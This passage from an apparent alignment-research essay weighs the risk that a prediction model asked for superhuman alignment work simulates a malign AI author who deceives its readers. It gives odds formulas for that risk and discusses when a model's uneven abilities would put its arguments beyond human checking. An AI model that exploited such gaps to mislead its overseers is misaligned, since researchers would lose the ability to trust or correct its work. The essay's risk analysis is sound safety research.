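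A better use is to set the prompt five years in the future and ask what alignment researchers wish they had done instead. People might disagree with the answer but still learn about a dead end without spending five years in it. In the dispute about the mouse, they could ask which of the fifty definitions researchers later abandoned, and why. A good reason, such as an example that a definition gets wrong, is often easy to check once someone has pointed it out. This would not help with a mistake that the whole field was still making after five years.

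Asking for superhuman research is the worst choice here, because people who can't judge human work would have no defence against an author trying to deceive them.

Nobody yet knows which row of the table is right, and different rows may apply to different parts of alignment research. That is a good reason to start with ordinary human-level requests. They help most if the main shortage is hours of competent work. If a lot of competent work makes no progress on a problem, that is some evidence that the problem needs something else.

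### When only superhuman work will do

The hardest case is a problem that no human could solve, because people need superhuman research exactly where asking for it is most dangerous. Lucassen and colleagues give a rule for how unlikely a request can be before it is certainly not worth making. Let $O_m$ be the predictor's prior odds that a malign AI exists, and let $O_s$ be the odds of success by the best other method. The probability of the requested text in a world without a malign AI should never fall below

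$$O_m \times O_s$$

If $O_m$ is about 1 in 10,000 and another method has a 50% chance of success, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the other method has only a 1% chance, the limit falls to about 1 in a million. So people with no good alternatives can justify much riskier requests, at least if failing with the other method is as bad as receiving a malign answer.

But if the insight is beyond every human, the chance that people would write the text is zero, and no amount of desperation makes a human author likely. Any real solution has to come from an aligned AI. If $a$ is the predictor's probability that such an AI exists and would write the text, and $m$ is the same probability for a malign one, the chance of an honest author is

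$$\frac{a}{a+m}$$

Only the ratio between the two possibilities matters, even if both are remote. If each is 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting the aligned AI is 50%, and if the aligned AI is nine times as likely, the chance is 90%. Adding stories about aligned AIs to the training data might improve this ratio, as in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, the predictor will rate aligned superhuman AIs as likely mainly if it predicts that people will learn how to align them. The request is therefore most dangerous when people are furthest from a solution. Even these chances are optimistic, because an honest AI could also be wrong.

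The usual reply is that people should first use human-level research to find a safer way to get superhuman work they could trust, rather than to find the missing insight itself. This could be much easier, since people have built chess programs that play far better than they do without first understanding chess at that level. But an alignment researcher's trustworthiness is harder to test than a chess program's skill, which can be measured by wins and losses. Soares would say that getting trustworthy work from a superhuman mind is the alignment problem itself. If so, the plan would require human-level researchers to solve the same problem they can't solve now.

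Both claims could be partly true. People may be able to find a safe method for one limited task, such as producing proofs that a computer can check, even if they can't find a general method. They would then have to work out whether the missing insight can take that form.

Trying human-level research first also has the advantage that people can still make the risky request later. Suppose this research has a 20% chance of finding a safe method, while an immediate superhuman request has a 30% chance of success. The immediate request looks better if people can choose only one. If they try human-level research first and take the 30% gamble only when it fails, their overall chance is

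$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44$$

The later gamble will probably be worse, since $m$ rises as AI becomes more capable. But waiting is better unless the delay cuts the later gamble's chance of success from 30% to below 12.5%. And if people can stop building more capable AI after the research fails, they may not have to take the gamble. Asking for superhuman research is therefore easiest to justify when a company has almost no time left and can't persuade its rivals to stop, conditions that also make it hard to check the answer.

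People might also be able to postpone the problem. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* suggests that large numbers of fast AI agents, only somewhat smarter than people, could provide many of the benefits of superintelligence and would probably be notably safer. If so, developers would not need to align a vastly superhuman mind to get better medicine or cheaper energy. But they could do without the missing insight only as long as nobody else builds such a mind, and the same essay raises the concern that developers are already on the way to building one.

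### Whether the first powerful models stayed below the human limit

The case for human-level requests also depends on Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 hope that the first transformative language models would stay below the max-human level. Whether the models of 2026 are transformative is debatable, but they are capable enough to test part of this hope.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that a model may have passed the max-human level, though an ideal team with five years and no distractions could quite possibly have found the Navier–Stokes proof and at least some of GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's problems. Nobody can assemble that team to check, so a model might pass the max-human level without anyone being sure.

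The models are much further below the limit in open-ended research, judging by the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. According to Transformer, Leike thinks researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman yet, and Hubinger agrees. Hubinger also describes most current models as pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. So the hope about ability seems to have held so far, at least for alignment research.

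The answer matters less than it would have in 2023, because staying below the limit protects people only if the model is still predicting a human author.

Another concern is that models' abilities are uneven. A model could surpass the best human mathematicians while its judgement about open-ended research was still worse than a good graduate student's. Its technical arguments would then become hard for people to check before it could help much with conceptual alignment research. The max-human level is a separate limit for each task, and the 2023 plan works best if models become useful for alignment before they pass that limit in anything that would help them deceive their readers.

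Developers have begun the other half of the plan, which is to use these models to align their successors. For example, Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished Opus 4.8. But that task came with a score, and no comparable result yet shows an AI system settling a conceptual question that human alignment researchers could not settle.
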